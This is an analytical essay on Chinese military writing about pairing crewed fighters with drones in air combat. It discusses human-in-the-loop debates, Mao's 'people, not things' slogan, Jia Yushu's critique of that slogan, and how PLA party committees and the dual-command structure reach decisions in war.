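# Chinese military writing on human-machine teaming in air combat and the role of the party committee

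## The question, the terms and the Chinese sources

In manned-unmanned teaming, a crewed fighter and one or more drones fly and fight as a single formation. China's air force has publicly shown interest in the idea. Kristin Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that one of its pilots, Liu Qihong, speculated in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV about teaming a J-20 stealth fighter with four drones. *China Shows Off GJ-11 Flying With Crewed Fighters, Teases New Platform*, by Chen Chuanren, describes an air force film of a GJ-11 combat drone in close formation with two crewed fighters, a J-20 and a J-16D.

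Suppose Liu's formation is over the sea and one of the drones, flying well ahead of him, detects an aircraft that may be hostile. The drone carries a missile and has a better shot than the fighter. Before it fires, the pilot, a commander on the ground or software aboard the drone must judge that the contact is an enemy, that it is worth a missile, and that nothing in the orders forbids the shot. There is little time to decide, because two aircraft flying head-on at 270 metres a second each close a gap of 50 kilometres in about a minute and a half.

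Any air force that plans for such formations faces this problem, but Chinese officers face it with two inherited commitments. The first is Mao Zedong's claim that people, not things, decide wars. A writer who proposes letting software decide when to fire has to explain how that claim still holds. The second is the Communist Party's direct leadership of the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the party's army, and the Central Military Commission, a party body under Xi Jinping, commands it. Within a unit, a party committee (党委) leads collectively in both war and peace. The unit's commander shares authority with a political commissar (政治委员) of equal rank, who usually serves as the committee's secretary. Chinese writers call this the dual-command structure (双首长制).

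The scene over the sea therefore raises two questions: whether a human or a machine should decide to fire, and how a party committee, whose members decide major matters together, can lead when a decision takes seconds. Answering one does not settle the other. A pilot could personally approve every missile while the committee had no part in the choice. A committee could also exercise a sort of collective leadership by meeting the day before, agreeing on targets and limits, and sending out drones that fire without further human approval.

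### The terms

Chinese authors write about both manned-unmanned teaming (有人/无人协同) and human-machine coordination (人机协同), which English translations often blur. Teaming means crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating in one formation. Coordination is wider and covers any sharing of tasks or decisions between people and machines, including software in a headquarters without drones. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defence University, whose articles Iida summarises in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes human-machine decision-making as a division of labour. In his account, people contribute creativity, flexibility and initiative and keep the high-level decisions that need some artistry, while machines contribute speed and precision and process the data. A pilot who directs every manoeuvre of the drones in a formation is teaming with them without sharing decisions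 in this sense.

Military writers in China and abroad describe the human's position in relation to a loop. A person in the loop (人在回路中) controls each action, so in the example the drone acts only when Liu approves. A person on the loop (人在回路上) supervises, so the drone proceeds unless Liu stops it. A person outside the loop (人在回路外) sets the task beforehand and leaves the machine to carry it out. Command by intervention, a recurring phrase in Chinese writing on mixed formations, is close to having a person on the loop, since the drones act on instructions and the human steps in when necessary.

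The middle position, on the loop, requires that the supervisor have time to notice, understand and object. If four drones each find a target within the same few seconds, a pilot who is also flying his own aircraft may in practice be out of the loop, even if regulations place him on it. The three labels also don't specify which human they refer to. This matters for a party army, where "the human" could be a pilot, a ground commander or a standing committee in a command post.

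The loop in these phrases often merges with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act, in Chinese 观察、判断、决策、行动), which the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. Each side in a fight repeats the cycle, and the faster side acts on a situation that the other has not yet understood. Drones could greatly shorten the observing and the acting, but if a person still does the deciding, that person becomes the slowest part. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington research institute CSBA, reports that Chinese strategists expect intelligent drones to accelerate the cycle enormously and rate the air as the domain with the most potential for autonomy. They foresee crewed "mothership" fighters that direct autonomous drones, and swarms that overwhelm an enemy by numbers.

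Intelligentised warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for war shaped by artificial intelligence. It follows mechanised warfare (机械化战争), in which armies won by physical destruction, and informatised warfare (信息化战争), in which they win through information, using joint operations and attacks that paralyse the enemy's chain of command. English translations of the newest term vary. The government's translators wrote "intelligent warfare" in the 2019 defence white paper, as quoted by War on the Rocks, while Iida uses "intelligentized warfare" for the same passage.

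Chinese authors agree on the term more than on its meaning. Li Shijiang and two co-authors, also from the National Defence University, define it as warfare that relies mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai's definition includes networked systems, intelligent weapons and seven domains, one of them cognitive. They disagree most about whether the new stage breaks with informatised warfare. Li Shijiang's group compares it to the arrival of gunpowder and the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatised warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering allows for both views, depending on how far AI develops.

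This disagreement matters for command. If intelligentised warfare is an advanced stage of what the PLA already does, the PLA can keep its existing chain of command and add better tools, but if it is a rupture, the chain itself may need to change. Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* in February 2019 that the vertical structure from high command down to units in the field would no longer be viable.

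### How much weight a Chinese text carries

A sentence about autonomous drones means something different in a government white paper than in an engineer's journal article. The most authoritative sources are the defence white papers, which the State Council Information Office publishes. Their wording is deliberate, and a change in it marks a change of official position. Iida compares the papers of 2015 and 2019. The 2015 paper made "informatized local wars" the basic point for military preparation. The 2019 paper repeated that war was moving towards informatisation and added that intelligentised warfare was "on the horizon". That statement does not cover who commands.

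*The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) is the next best guide, and a fuller one. Two rival schools publish books under this title. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, the Academy of Military Sciences issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and the National Defence University issued its own in 1999 and 2015, then revised the latter in 2017 and 2020. The books are collective works (35 scholars wrote the 2013 edition) that explain strategy to officers but do not set policy. Even so, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute calls the 2020 text "a capstone document" on current strategy in its translation series, *In Their Own Words*.

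Taiwan in Perspective's *People's Liberation Army Textbooks Science of Campaigns 2006 and Science of Strategy* (2015) quotes Peter Mattis, an American analyst of the PLA, who wrote that anyone who ranks *Unrestricted Warfare* above *The Science of Military Strategy* offers little insight into how the Chinese military has settled on waging war. *Unrestricted Warfare* is famous abroad, but it represents only the views of the two PLA colonels who wrote it. The same caution applies to more recent single-author books on AI and war, such as Wu Mingxi's *Intelligent Wars* (2020), which can be inventive and well informed but which no institution has to endorse.

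Periodicals fall between the official books and the private ones. *China Military Science* (中国军事科学), the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, carries theoretical debate among senior researchers. In April 2016 it published a summary of a workshop on the Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, and on what the match meant for military command. *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, prints short essays on future war in its Military Forum (军事论坛) pages. An essay's appearance there shows that the editors found its ideas acceptable, but does not make those ideas doctrine.

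Two articles from 2019 show why the distinction matters. In January, Li Minghai wrote in *PLA Daily* that, with enough progress in neural networks, AI might make strategic decisions without human involvement. In April, Yuan Yun and two colleagues from the Academy of Military Sciences argued in the same newspaper that humans must keep the final say at the strategic level however fast AI improves. The two articles cannot both be doctrine, and an analyst who quoted only one as "the PLA's view" would mislead the reader.

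The newspapers of the separate services rank lower and often make bolder claims. The China Maritime Studies Institute (2024), at the US Naval War College, translated an article on uncrewed warfare from the Chinese navy's official newspaper. The writer says intelligent unmanned systems have "strong autonomous decision-making capability", so they don't have to wait for a command post in the rear and can strike targets that appear only briefly. His example is the American raid of January 2020 that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, which is a poor one because the American president ordered that strike and a remote crew flew the drone. The institute notes that the newspaper ran a series of such articles to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare, so this one is better evidence of what sailors were reading than of what the navy had decided.

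Technical journals have little political authority, but the engineers who write in them admit difficulties that the essayists pass over. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025), from an American defence research organisation, draws on such articles. These writers regard the tactical inflexibility of autonomous systems as a serious weakness and doubt that Chinese uncrewed weapons can yet respond well to unfamiliar surroundings or attacks. Many therefore favour teaming, in which a nearby pilot supplies experience, intuition and initiative. Some technical writers also have a commercial interest. Wang Li, who urged China in 2017 to pursue "disruptive technologies" such as AI, worked at an academy of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned supplier of military electronics.

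### Where Chinese authors discuss autonomy

Authors in newspapers and technical journals write openly about how much a machine may decide. Iida reports that Yuan Yun's group would give AI systems command authority in some tactical actions, such as air defence, where people react too slowly. The 2019 white paper's sentence on intelligentised warfare does not specify which decisions machines may make.

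The position of the strategy textbooks is harder to establish. According to its postscript, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* was revised partly to keep up with the shift from informatisation to intelligentisation. The editors therefore had AI in mind, but that statement does not show how much they would let a drone decide alone.

Readers who want to check the book but don't read Chinese will probably use the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation of the 2020 edition, which the institute produced by machine translation and published with a warning about errors. Chinese distinguishes 自主 (autonomous, able to choose for itself) from 自动 (automatic), so a single mistranslation could remove a mention of autonomy or add one that isn't in the original.

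For CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles that party, government and PLA outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Such a sample captures the range of opinion far better than one textbook can, but it cannot show which opinions prevailed inside the PLA. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* sensibly advises anyone who works with such material to say which sources they chose and why, because there is too little reliable information.

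### What open sources cannot show

The PLA classifies its combat regulations and rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot look up whether a J-20 pilot may delegate a shot to a drone, or whose permission he needs first. Some party rules are also unavailable. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025) reports that the Central Military Commission did not release the full text of its new regulations on party inspections in the military, which took effect in February 2025. Analysts studying how a party committee supervises a drone unit therefore lack both the combat regulations and part of the party rules.

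Reports of training are more plentiful but also have gaps. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in April 2025* (2025) explains that PLA journalists do not give the true designations of units, except for the army's numbered group armies. They used to print five-digit cover numbers, which let readers follow one brigade from article to article, but the 2025 articles that Exovera examined omit these too. This makes it harder to tell whether two reports of fighters training with drones describe the same unit.

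Outsiders also cannot tell how autonomous the PLA's drones are. The PLA uses swarms of reconnaissance drones in exercises for amphibious landings and has tested drone formations in scenarios for blockading an island, but CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025) concludes that the swarms' degree of autonomy "is not clear". The air force's GJ-11 footage shows the drone holding its place beside a J-20, but not whether it is following a programmed route or commands from a ground operator or the J-20's pilot.

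Dissent is the hardest thing to find in these sources. Editors who answer to the Central Military Commission choose what *PLA Daily* prints, and they evidently let officers disagree in public about how far to trust AI. But an officer who believed that party committees should have no say once fighting starts probably could not have published that view. The absence of such articles is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the PLA holds it.

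## "People, not things, are decisive": from Mao in 1938 to the first drone writings

The claim that people decide wars comes from *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures that Mao gave between 26 May and 3 June 1938 in Yan'an, the Communists' wartime base. Japan had invaded China almost a year earlier. Its troops had just taken Xuzhou and were threatening Wuhan, and many Chinese who compared the two armies concluded that their country would lose. Mao (1938) quoted a letter from a student in Hunan who did propaganda work in the villages and whose relatives always said that China was doomed.

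### Whom Mao was answering

Mao forecast a long war in which China would first retreat, then hold the Japanese in a stalemate, and finally counter-attack and win. He was arguing against people who expected Japan to subjugate China, and against others who expected a quick victory because they thought the Soviet Union would send troops or one more battle would break the Japanese.

Mao wrote the line about people to defend that forecast. He said his opponents would object that China needed military and economic power equal to Japan's to draw level, and greater power to pull ahead, and that it could get neither. He called this the theory that "weapons decide everything" and replied that weapons are "an important factor in war" but that people, not things, are decisive.

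It is less clear who held the theory that weapons decide everything. An editorial note in Mao's *Selected Works* attributes it to the leaders of the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party then governing China, and names Chiang Kai-shek. But the historian Sang Bing (2019), in *《论持久战》的各方反响*, a study of how the lectures were received, describes the Kuomintang as stressing victory through spirit, obedience to the leader and static defence. That emphasis on spirit seems inconsistent with the theory, though Kuomintang leaders may have privately feared that weapons would decide the war. According to Sang, both parties already expected a long war, but the Communists wanted to mobilise and arm the population and to fight mainly a war of movement.

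Mao gave weapons more weight than the slogan suggests, and an officer who quoted him as a reason to neglect technology would be misreading him. In his reply he first argued that a small minority wielded Japan's power by coercion, while most Chinese, and in time most Japanese and most foreigners, would be on China's side. He then predicted that China's military and economic power would grow, that Japan's would shrink, and that other countries might lend China theirs. He therefore accepted that China had to close much of the material gap and disputed only the claim that it couldn't. Later in the lectures he called for a modernised army with better technical equipment, "without which we cannot drive the enemy back across the Yalu River".

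By "people" Mao mostly meant a population that knows why it is fighting. In his account, political mobilisation starts with telling every soldier and civilian the aim of the war, then gives them a programme for reaching it and keeps linking that programme to their own lives through newspapers, plays, schools and word of mouth. He expected this to create "a vast sea in which to drown the enemy" and to make up for inferior arms. He also wanted officers to stop beating their men and to share their hardships, because soldiers who understood the war's purpose would make better use of whatever equipment they had.

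### Three claims in one slogan

An author who repeats the slogan today may mean that a side wins more through its people's numbers, morale and political support than through its weapons. He may mean that people design, build or launch even the most advanced machine. Or he may mean that people should make the decisions, which in air combat would require a human to choose the target or at least approve the shot.

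Mao argued at length that people cause victory, but he wrote only one sentence on how weapons depend on people, saying that military and economic power "is necessarily wielded by people". He did not argue that a human must make each decision, since machines that could make decisions hardly existed in 1938.

That requirement does not follow from the rest either. Officers and soldiers also made the decisions in the Japanese army, which Mao expected to lose, so he cannot have thought that human decision-making would determine who won. Conversely, if a country's whole population supported a war, its factories made drones by the thousand and its reservists launched them, software could still pick the targets. If that country won, its people would have caused the victory in Mao's sense, although no one had approved any of the shots.

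The fact that people make and use weapons helps even less, because it is true of every weapon, from a rifle to a fully autonomous drone, and so cannot show which are acceptable. People design, build and lay a naval mine, for example, but nobody decides which ship sets it off.

The lectures come closest to arguing for human decision in the passage on man's "conscious dynamic role". Mao argued that material conditions only make victory possible. To win, people must derive ideas from the facts, draw up plans and strategies, and act on them. He held that this ability distinguishes human beings from all other beings. Commanders cannot go beyond what conditions allow, but within those limits they "can direct the performance of many a drama".

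This argument is about the direction of wars and campaigns, and applying it to every missile would be a stretch. It also rests on a factual claim, that only human beings can work from the evidence to a plan. If a program could do part of that work, the argument would give no reason to reserve that part for humans. A writer who still wanted a human to decide would need a further premise, perhaps that people judge better, that someone has to answer for a killing, or that only a person can weigh what a shot means politically. Mao's text best supports the last of these, since he insisted that war "cannot for a single moment be separated from politics", and the party's claim to lead its army in combat is close to the same idea.

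Chinese editors have printed the old slogan beside proposals for automation. In March 2023, one page of PLA Daily's Military Forum carried both (PLA Daily, 2023). In one article, Xia Chengxiao and Zhang Hongmei repeated that people, not things, are the main factor in victory, and took this to mean relying on the masses and drawing strategic wisdom from them. In another, Peng Hai and two co-authors predicted that "intelligent staff officers" would replace much of the human staff in supporting decisions, controlling operations and assessing results. They wanted tactical units to match themselves to tasks, within rules that keep the fighting in line with the commander's intent. The two articles are compatible because the first is about the source of an army's strength and the second is about who does the staff work.

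### Command automation and the Gulf War

Automation in the PLA raised no such difficulty for its first decades. *Command Confrontation* (2025), a paper for a Dutch research institute by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, traces "command automation" (指挥自动化) to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai decided to set up a pilot project in the Second Artillery Force, which operated China's missiles. After a promising demonstration, the Central Military Commission decided in 1978 to extend the work throughout the force, and Deng Xiaoping personally backed it. The PLA developed and began installing these systems during the 1980s, but China's computing and communications lagged too far behind for quick results.

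The systems were less radical than the term suggests. Kania compares them to what Western armed forces call C3 (command, control and communications). They carried reports up and orders down, and officers still decided what to order. Mao could have approved of them, since he had asked for better equipment himself.

The Gulf War of 1991 was harder to reconcile with Mao's view. Iraq's large army lost within weeks to an American-led coalition with far better sensors, communications and precision weapons. According to The National Interest's *The Next U.S.-China Arms Race*, the war forced the PLA to confront the full extent of its backwardness in information technology. It also lent support to an objection close to the one Mao had answered in 1938. A loyal reader of Mao could reply that Iraqi soldiers had little stake in the war, and that a mobilised people would have held out. That may be right,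 but it gives little guidance to an officer preparing for a short war over an island or a stretch of sea, where the population cannot overwhelm the enemy.

The PLA responded by studying the American way of war and acquiring the technology. Kania describes how Chinese officers and scientists examined network-centric warfare, in which linked sensors, commanders and weapons share one picture of the battle. NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 reinforced the lesson. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during that campaign, an accident that Beijing at first took to be deliberate, China's leaders sped up work on weapons that could exploit an opponent's weak points. They noticed that a force that fights through networks also depends on them, and in the following decades the PLA prioritized cyber and electronic attack.

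The PLA's early command systems could not easily share information between services, so in the early 2000s the Central Military Commission issued an outline and regulations for command automation, and the General Staff Department developed a common command platform for joint operations. The PLA also developed joint datalinks, which Kania thinks it probably modelled on American and NATO ones. A fighter pilot needs such links to direct a drone, so the reforms helped make mixed formations possible, although their purpose was more general.

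Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that informatisation shaped PLA thought from the 1990s until the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* put intelligentised warfare first. During that period, Chinese authors began to describe a coming kind of war that would be "unmanned, intangible, silent" (无人、无形、无声). Since 无人 literally means "without people", anyone defending Mao's 1938 slogan had to explain where the people were in such a war.

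### The people who fly the drones

People still operate drones from the ground. Kania's 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge, *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army*, examined how the PLA chose and trained these operators. She pointed out that the larger drones often need more people than a crewed aircraft does, and that an air force gains little from buying drones without preparing operators.

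China had flown drones for decades by then. It obtained a radio-controlled target drone, the La-17, from the Soviet Union in the 1950s, copied it after the two countries fell out, and successfully tested the copy in December 1966. PLA engineers also took apart American Firebee drones shot down over North Vietnam and built their own version. The Army Artillery Academy did not open the first course for drone operators and technicians until 1994, and the PLA drafted an outline for training and evaluating drone units in 2001. Kania considers the outline surprisingly early, although its contents are unknown. By 2017 nearly a dozen military academies were teaching the subject, but she could not judge how good the teaching was.

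In practice, the PLA's drone units depended heavily on a few individuals. Master Sergeant Ju Xiaocheng, who ran a launch site under the Army Artillery Academy, had trained an estimated 80 per cent of the PLA's drone specialists. The PLA's own media admitted that instruction in the mid-2000s was often "reliant on a single person's experience". Major Li Changyong took command of an army drone battalion in 2012, found no adequate regulations for its aircraft, and compiled lengthy ones himself after consulting the manufacturers and technicians. By 2016 his battalion had a flight simulation room. Kania found similar stories about other army units but could not tell how widely such local fixes had spread. Some units may also have flown less than they wanted because they had to compete with crewed aircraft for airspace.

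The air force drew some of its drone pilots from its fighter pilots. Li Hao switched in 2010, when he could no longer continue flying crewed aircraft. He took part in the air force's Red Sword exercise in 2012, when it first brought in drones for reconnaissance, and in 2014 he piloted the GJ-1, a propeller-driven armed drone, in its first live-fire strike in a joint exercise. He also wrote training requirements for other drone pilots. He spoke enthusiastically in the Chinese press of a "golden combination" of the new unmanned forces with new crewed aircraft and tactics, some years before the air force showed a GJ-11 flying beside a J-20.

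Much of this evidence, including Ju's record of 100 per cent accuracy in launches, comes from profiles in military media, which are written to celebrate their subjects. The gaps they report, such as a missing manual, are more believable because an editor has little reason to invent them. Xi Jinping singled Ju out at a meeting of military delegates in March 2016 and told him to "cultivate good personnel", which suggests that the leadership knew how little expertise there was.

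Kania saw no obvious resistance to drones inside the PLA, whereas American pilots had reportedly been reluctant to leave the cockpit for a control station. She suggested that the PLA's peacetime build-up had spared it the strain of constant operations, and that drones had prestige as one of the "new-type forces". She also found that PLA theorists had started to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. The distinction appeared in a patent for a system that would let one operator control several drones. Such a system changes what it means to say that people use weapons, because the operator no longer flies each aircraft and plays a smaller part in any single action as the number of aircraft grows.

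### AlphaGo and the commander

Until 2016, a Chinese officer could think of machines as better hands, legs, eyes and ears for the people in command. That year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, and in 2017 it beat the Chinese player Ke Jie at Wuzhen. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), written just after the second match, uses the two matches to introduce how the Chinese military saw future war.

Go matters more than chess in Chinese thinking about strategy, and Mao had used it in the same 1938 lectures. He compared the war, in which Japanese columns surrounded Chinese forces while guerrillas surrounded the Japanese, to a game of weichi (Go), and guerrilla bases to moves that dominate space on the board. Planning several encirclements ahead was a good example of what he meant by man's conscious dynamic role, and now a program was doing something like it better than the best human players.

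Chinese officers soon discussed the matter. Kania cites the workshop that *China Military Science* reported in April 2016 and an article in the same journal that July, in which Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya wrote about the challenges military command would face in an age of intelligent machines. In August the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, writing in the party's theoretical journal *Seeking Truth*, stressed the importance of using AI and big data for decisions in joint command. The August article may not have been a response to AlphaGo, since it was framed as a study of Xi's remarks on a visit to the joint command centre. From 2017, however, national plans endorsed the use of AI to support command decisions.

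The timing also mattered because in 2015 Chinese military leaders, including Xi, had begun to complain of "five incapables" (五个不会). They said some commanders could not judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA responded with more realistic exercises against opposing forces and reforms to officer education, but leaders who doubt their commanders' judgement also have an obvious motive to be interested in software that might assist or replace it.

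Go is a poor model of war in some respects, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither player needs public support to continue. PLA specialists in command and wargaming acknowledged that a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a game. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, predicted in this period that a combination of human and machine intelligence would be the highest form of intelligence. He did not choose between the two, and authors since 2017 have disagreed about how to combine them.

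Kania finds the PLA's debate in these years relatively pragmatic. PLA writers focused more than American and NATO officers on finding combinations of people and machines that would work in battle, and were less inclined to treat established forms of human control as an absolute requirement. Mao's slogan does not address who approves a shot, so it need not have made Chinese officers stricter about human control.

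### Jia Yushu's objection

The sharpest Chinese criticism of the formula came from outside the armed forces' journals. Jia Yushu (2020), a researcher in the philosophy of technology at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attacked the idea that people are the decisive factor and that equipment in the end depends on them. His three-page essay, *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and Equipment in Modernised Warfare"), appeared in a journal of engineering studies. Jia allowed that the statement might hold as abstract philosophy, but wrote that applying it to actual wars invites ridicule, because people and equipment both come in many kinds and no formula can settle every case. He blamed a habit of treating principles as sacred dogma.

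Jia first asked whether "people" in the formula means those who operate the equipment, those who develop it or those who own it. The formula was true of operators in the age of swords and spears, when a master could get more out of a blade than anyone else and might even win bare-handed. It held less well once war was mechanised, and theorists such as Alfred Mahan, who gave the decisive role to sea power, and Giulio Douhet, who gave it to air power, put weapons first. In the intelligent age, Jia argued, operators will be the first people whom machines displace. Developers have grown steadily more important, but they don't fight, so they cannot decide a battle. Owners have the best claim of the three because they can raise armies and start wars, but each war sets one group of owners against another, and neither can settle the result alone. Jia concluded that the outcome depends on the equipment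 both sides possess and that "people" in the formula refers to no identifiable group.

Jia described weapons as an extension of the fist, vehicles of the legs, radar and reconnaissance of the eyes and ears, and command systems of the brain. He wrote that equipment also releases natural forces that only science can reach, since no craftsman could have produced an atomic bomb without Einstein's equation. A modern weapon therefore contains the knowledge and labour of all humanity, which is why it can be decisive. On this view, the belief that weapons decide everything credits human reason rather than belittling people, and its real opposite is the belief that willpower decides everything. Jia called the belief in willpower a tumour on modern civilisation that disregards human life and amounts to throwing eggs against rocks.

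Next he showed that the answer changes with what one holds constant. His example is Guan Yu, a third-century general whose legendary blade no one else could handle. If every fighter has the same blade, the man decides the outcome. If the man stays the same and only his weapon changes, the weapon decides, since Guan Yu would be better off with a machine gun than with his blade. When both vary, equipment changes faster than people do, because each generation of inventors builds on the last. In the fourth case, the people who matter move into the background, to the design offices, and equipment develops towards systems that determine their own actions.

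Jia then went much further than most officers would. He argued that ammunition had made the soldier's arm dispensable, vehicles his legs, and sensors his eyes and ears, and that AI would do the same to his brain, so modern equipment was becoming the warrior. He expected the number of soldiers to fall sharply and their work to shift from fighting wars to designing them. He thought civilian specialists, who design the equipment, should have equal standing with soldiers, and he criticised the practice of classing them as service staff. He also expected a culture of heroic will to dissolve as more people left the battlefield, and he hoped machines would keep people away from war and defend values such as freedom, democracy and equality.

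His argument about owners has a flaw. He reasons that since neither side can settle a war alone, equipment settles it, but each side's equipment also meets the other's. Some difference between the two sides decides the war, and it may lie in training, numbers or morale as easily as in machines. He also begins by finding no identifiable people behind the formula but ends by naming the designers. His forecast that machines will become the warriors does not show that an air force should let them.

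The core of the criticism still holds despite these objections. In the formation from the opening example, the decisive person might be Liu in his J-20, the engineer who trained the drone's recognition software, the officer who set its targets the day before, or the official who chose which drone to buy. The slogan fits all of them, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The criticism applies more to later users of the slogan than to Mao, who said in 1938 that he meant a mobilised population, soldiers who understood the war, and commanders who planned from the facts. Jia's three candidates include neither the population nor the commanders.

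## How a party committee commands in war

The Chinese Communist Party has kept its own organisation inside its army from the beginning. On 1 August 1927, the day the PLA celebrates as its founding, troops under Communist leadership rose against the Nationalists at Nanchang, and the party set up a Front Committee to direct them. Li Nan (2022), in *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*, traces the idea of political officers to the Soviet Red Army during the Russian civil war. Advisers from the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for foreign Communist parties, brought it to China in the 1920s, when the Nationalists and Communists were allied against the warlords. The alliance collapsed in 1927. Many officers and men in the new Red Army came from Nationalist or warlord forces, and the party doubted their loyalty, so it sent representatives into the units to supervise them.

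The Taiwanese officer Chen Chin-ping (2004), in *從中共新修訂「政工條例」探討「以黨領軍」之發展*, a study of the PLA's political work regulations, dates the army's lasting party structure to 1927–1929. In September 1927 Mao reorganised his troops at the village of Sanwan so that every squad had a party group, every company a branch, and every battalion and regiment a committee. In December 1929 delegates of the Fourth Red Army met at Gutian, in Fujian province, and resolved to strengthen the party's leadership over the troops and correct what they called non-proletarian thinking. The army's first political work regulations, drafted in 1930, grew out of the Gutian resolution. Chen and Chuang (2021), in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」之戰略涵義*, a later study of the regulations, note that the drafters also borrowed from Soviet codes and from the Nationalist army's own rules on political work.

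The party gave up dual command only once, briefly in the late 1930s, when the Red Army was joining the Nationalist forces against Japan. According to *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023), a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, disloyalty rose almost at once and Mao soon restored the political organisations. The commentary cites no cases of disloyalty, and the party has an obvious interest in remembering the episode as a warning. But Mao plainly drew that lesson, writing in 1938 that the party commands the gun and the gun must never command the party.

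After the Korean War, many commanders were convinced that the PLA had to rethink its organisation and tactics as well as its weapons. But the 1954 regulations, the first since the party had taken power, confirmed the existing principle of a division of responsibility between the leading officers under the unified, collective leadership of the party committee (党委统一的集体领导下的首长分工负责制). Under this principle, which Chinese texts still repeat, the committee makes the decisions, and the commander and the commissar each carry out part of them.

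### From a major issue to an order

Suppose a theatre command orders Liu's brigade to keep mixed formations over a stretch of sea for a week. The brigade's party committee must discuss the order if it raises a "major issue" (重大问题). Yuhan Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, lists military affairs, political work, personnel readiness and logistics as major issues, so a week of combat patrols would surely qualify. But a handbook for party committees from the air force's publishing house, quoted by Li Nan, refers to all major issues in "unit construction" (部队建设), a phrase that suggests peacetime work more than battle. Neither account gives a threshold of size or risk, so the officers who draw up the committee's agenda have a good deal of discretion.

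In January 2021, PLA Daily reported that the party committee of the 77th Group Army, a ground force formation, had met in peacetime to discuss training and set new demands for its commanders, with fighting in cold, high mountains in mind. The newspaper also described a recent examination of the group army's senior officers, in which a commander from a special operations brigade had to judge the situation and devise tactics for the plateau on the spot. In this case the committee decided what its commanders should be able to do, while an individual officer improvised the tactics.

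Day-to-day leadership belongs to the standing committee, which Yuhan Lim puts at about five or six leading members. The commissar is normally secretary and the commander deputy secretary, though Li Nan notes that a more senior commander sometimes becomes secretary. All members are nominally equal, and the secretary does not simply give orders to the rest. Some scholars cited by Lim argue that commanders and their subordinates outnumber the political officers, which in practice would leave the commissar weaker than the commander. Lim considers the evidence for this uncertain.

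The commander's staff drafts the plan for the patrols. According to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper on the Chinese ground force, the committee then reviews the draft, the political officer approves it on the party's behalf, and the commander gives final approval. Under the rules Chen cites, members should also discuss matters individually before the meeting and decide at the meeting (个别酝酿、会议决定). If officers follow these rules, the commissar and the commander will know most objections before anyone votes and will have had a chance to settle their own differences.

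The committee then votes, and both leaders are supposed to accept the result as final. According to the US Army paper, major decisions also require consensus between the two leaders. These statements are easy to reconcile when the leaders agree. If they disagree, the vote can settle the matter, but only if there is time to hold it and the other members, most of whom work for one of the two, are willing to take sides.

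For Liu's patrols, the committee might choose the flight group, set the number of sorties, decide how much risk to the aircraft to accept, and settle what the brigade does if a foreign fighter comes close. The party also expects the committee to consider political consequences. In June 2021 an article in PLA Daily told party organisations to do this both when planning their work and when carrying out tasks. A committee that took this seriously would ask whether the brigade could shoot down a foreign aircraft and what doing so might mean for Beijing.

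After the committee votes, the commander is responsible for military and operational matters and the commissar for party and political work, but their duties overlap. Article 63 of the 2003 political work regulations, as Chen quotes it, makes the two joint heads of the unit, jointly responsible for all its work under the committee's leadership. The commissar helps draw up operational plans and signs the orders alongside the commander, so he still has a say in military decisions after the vote.

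The political commissar also has his own channel to higher headquarters, because his chain of command runs through the political officer at the next level up. Accounts differ on how far this threatens the commander's career. Yuhan Lim writes that the commissar gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance. The US Army paper says the commissar does not contribute to the commander's evaluation but does report on the commander's loyalty and adherence to party policy. The PLA promotes officers partly for loyalty, so the difference may matter little to a commander.

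### Acting first and reporting afterwards

The system allows for emergencies in which the committee has no time to meet. In his account of the 2003 regulations, Chen writes that all major issues must go to the committee first, except that in an emergency the leading officers may deal with matters as the moment requires, but must report afterwards and submit to inspection (除在緊急情況下，得由首長臨機處置外，事後報告，接受檢查). This is Chen's summary, and he gives no article number, although he quotes other articles of the same regulations word for word. He is an officer of a rival army and openly dislikes the system, so he is unlikely to have invented a clause that answers one of its critics' main complaints.

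Nobody outside the PLA can easily check whether the current regulations keep the same wording. The 2010 revision was still not public in full when Chen (2011) analysed it in *2010年共軍修頒「政工條例」之研究*. Chen and Chuang had the same difficulty with the February 2021 revision, so they worked from an official interview and newspaper commentaries, which give its length (ten chapters and 74 articles) and its themes. Recent foreign accounts, including Yuhan Lim's, still treat the exception as in force.

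These accounts describe the exception somewhat differently. In Chen's version, the leading officers (首长), a term that covers both the commander and the commissar, may act in an emergency. The US Army paper also allows either officer to act. Li Nan's version, which rests on the air force publisher's 2015 handbook, is broader in covering times of crisis and war, but it applies only to the commander. It gives him an "authority to command according to circumstances" (临机指挥权) without consulting the committee, and requires him to explain at a later meeting how he used it and what he achieved.

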